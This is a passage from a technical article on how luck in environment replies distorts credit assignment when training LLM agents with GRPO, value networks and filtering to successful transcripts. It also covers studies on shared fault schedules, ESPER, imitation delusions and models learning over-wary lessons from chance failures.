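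The rule still allows a model to learn from environment tokens. *ECHO* (2026) trains terminal agents with GRPO on their own tokens and adds a separate loss, independent of reward, for predicting the terminal's output. In the gamble, this second loss would teach the model that calls win 10% of the time, whereas unmasked DPO teaches it that they nearly always win. ECHO greatly improved predictions of terminal output on transcripts from a stronger model, while GRPO alone barely changed them.

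Learning to predict observations may improve an agent's decisions for reasons other than better prediction, though. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studied methods that train agents to predict the next observation, and replaced the true observations with mismatched ones. The trained agents still solved a wider range of tasks in 64 attempts than the base model. On VisualWebArena, a test of web navigation, training with random rewards raised this measure by 14.3%. Agents trained this way considered more actions and got stuck in loops less often, so some of the benefit comes from the training process rather than from knowledge of the environment.

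### Who gets the credit for a lucky reply?

Masking gives the correct average gradient, but luck still adds noise. In the gamble, a policy that calls half the time earns −2 on average. With that average as the baseline, a call gets a credit of +7 after a win and −3 after a loss, although the correct credit is −2 in both cases. A value estimate made after the call but before the reply would be −4, and using it in place of the final outcome gives the call a credit of −2 every time. The change in value when the reply arrives is due to luck, so no token receives credit for it.

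Common methods don't separate the effect of the model's choices from luck in the replies it receives. GRPO compares each transcript's total reward with the average for its prompt, so the credit each token gets depends on chance in every reply. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that this baseline is the value of the prompt rather than of the state the agent has reached, and describes a bias that grows over many turns. The advantage estimate at a given state is biased, but the average gradient is not, because the difference only changes the baseline, and the main problem is therefore noise in the gradient estimates.

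Methods with a value network differ in where they evaluate it. *VAGEN* (2025) skips the environment tokens, so the last token of a call gets credit for the change in value up to the start of the next turn, including any change due to chance. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that token-level values are hard to learn because some steps add one token and others add a whole block of outside text, so it estimates values once per turn. *VETTA* (2026) estimates both turn and token values, using one network with separate outputs. It centres the token advantages within each turn and combines them with the turn's advantage. These choices affect the quality of the estimates but do not change the optimum.

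*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) measured how much luck affects an agent's reward. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model handled customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault, such as a temporary failure, an outage or outdated data. The pattern of faults explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward on the same task before training, and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps.

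Sakib then gave all eight attempts at a task the same schedule of faults, so that comparisons within the group depended less on luck. Without the division by standard deviation, sharing the schedule leaves the average gradient unchanged. At eight checkpoints, it cut the variance of the gradient by 40% to 63%. Final success on tasks with faults averaged 66.8% with shared faults and 61.8% with independent faults, and was higher with sharing in all three pairs of runs. But over the whole learning curve, sharing did worse in one pair, so the experiment missed its preregistered target. Sharing also left more groups with nothing to learn from, because all eight attempts earned the same reward. This happened in more than half of the groups, compared with 13% under independent faults.

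### Imitating lucky successes

Developers can train agents with less compute by collecting many attempts and fine-tuning on the successful ones. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard method for language-model agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), the Kimi K3 model attempted 53,000 tasks in three software set-ups with network access, and 40,820 successful transcripts became training data for a smaller model. Because luck affects which attempts succeed, this filter can keep bad decisions and discard good ones.

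Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show how this goes wrong in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their example, one action always pays 1, while a second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, a third of the transcripts that earned 1 contain the second action. A model that imitates those transcripts takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if selecting for the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Selecting for high reward in a random environment usually changes them, for the same reason that conditioning on success produces optimism.

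Their remedy, ESPER, groups transcripts so that the grouping reveals nothing about chance events, and labels each transcript with its group's average return. The table shows each method's best performance, where 1 is the maximum. Decision Transformer imitates transcripts with a chosen return, and CQL estimates values.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
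| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

How much harm a filter does depends on its threshold and on whether training repeats. In the tool-call gamble, keeping only transcripts with a positive reward leaves only winning calls, so the imitator always calls. If the filter keeps every transcript that doesn't lose money, the imitator calls 9% of the time after one round and 1% after a second round on fresh samples. Repeated filtering of this kind follows the policy gradient for the probability of success, and the fresh samples reflect the gamble's poor odds, a correction that is missing from a single round on stored successes.

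Imitation can also fail because the transcript omits information that influenced the expert's choice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's transcripts doesn't know, so it picks at random, but it then predicts a prize with certainty because every choice in its data was correct. The correct probability is 50%. This problem arises even if nothing happens by chance after the choice.

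Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which are no evidence about hidden facts, and the environment's replies as ordinary evidence. Masking the replies doesn't achieve this, because the misleading link is between the expert's knowledge and the expert's actions. They add that conditioning on a desired return causes the same delusion, since the choice of a target reveals nothing about the world. An agent runs this risk when it learns from the transcripts of a better-informed teacher. If it learns from the results of its own actions instead, it can discover that its guesses are often wrong.

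Current language models show a different pattern in tests where they learn from written notes. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave eleven models a log showing that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and another 50% to 70%. Each model wrote a lesson from a previous run, and a fresh session of the same model read the log and the lesson before choosing a tool. When the lesson came from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

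The lessons made models too wary after bad luck, but had almost no measurable effect when the worse tool succeeded by luck. The excess wariness was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and small in the Claude and GPT models. Stating in the log that failures were independent cut the effect from 18 percentage points to 4. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

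The models in this experiment could check each lesson against the log, and their weights never changed. A model fine-tuned on successful transcripts has no log of the discarded failures, so the weak effect of lucky successes here may not carry over to fine-tuning.
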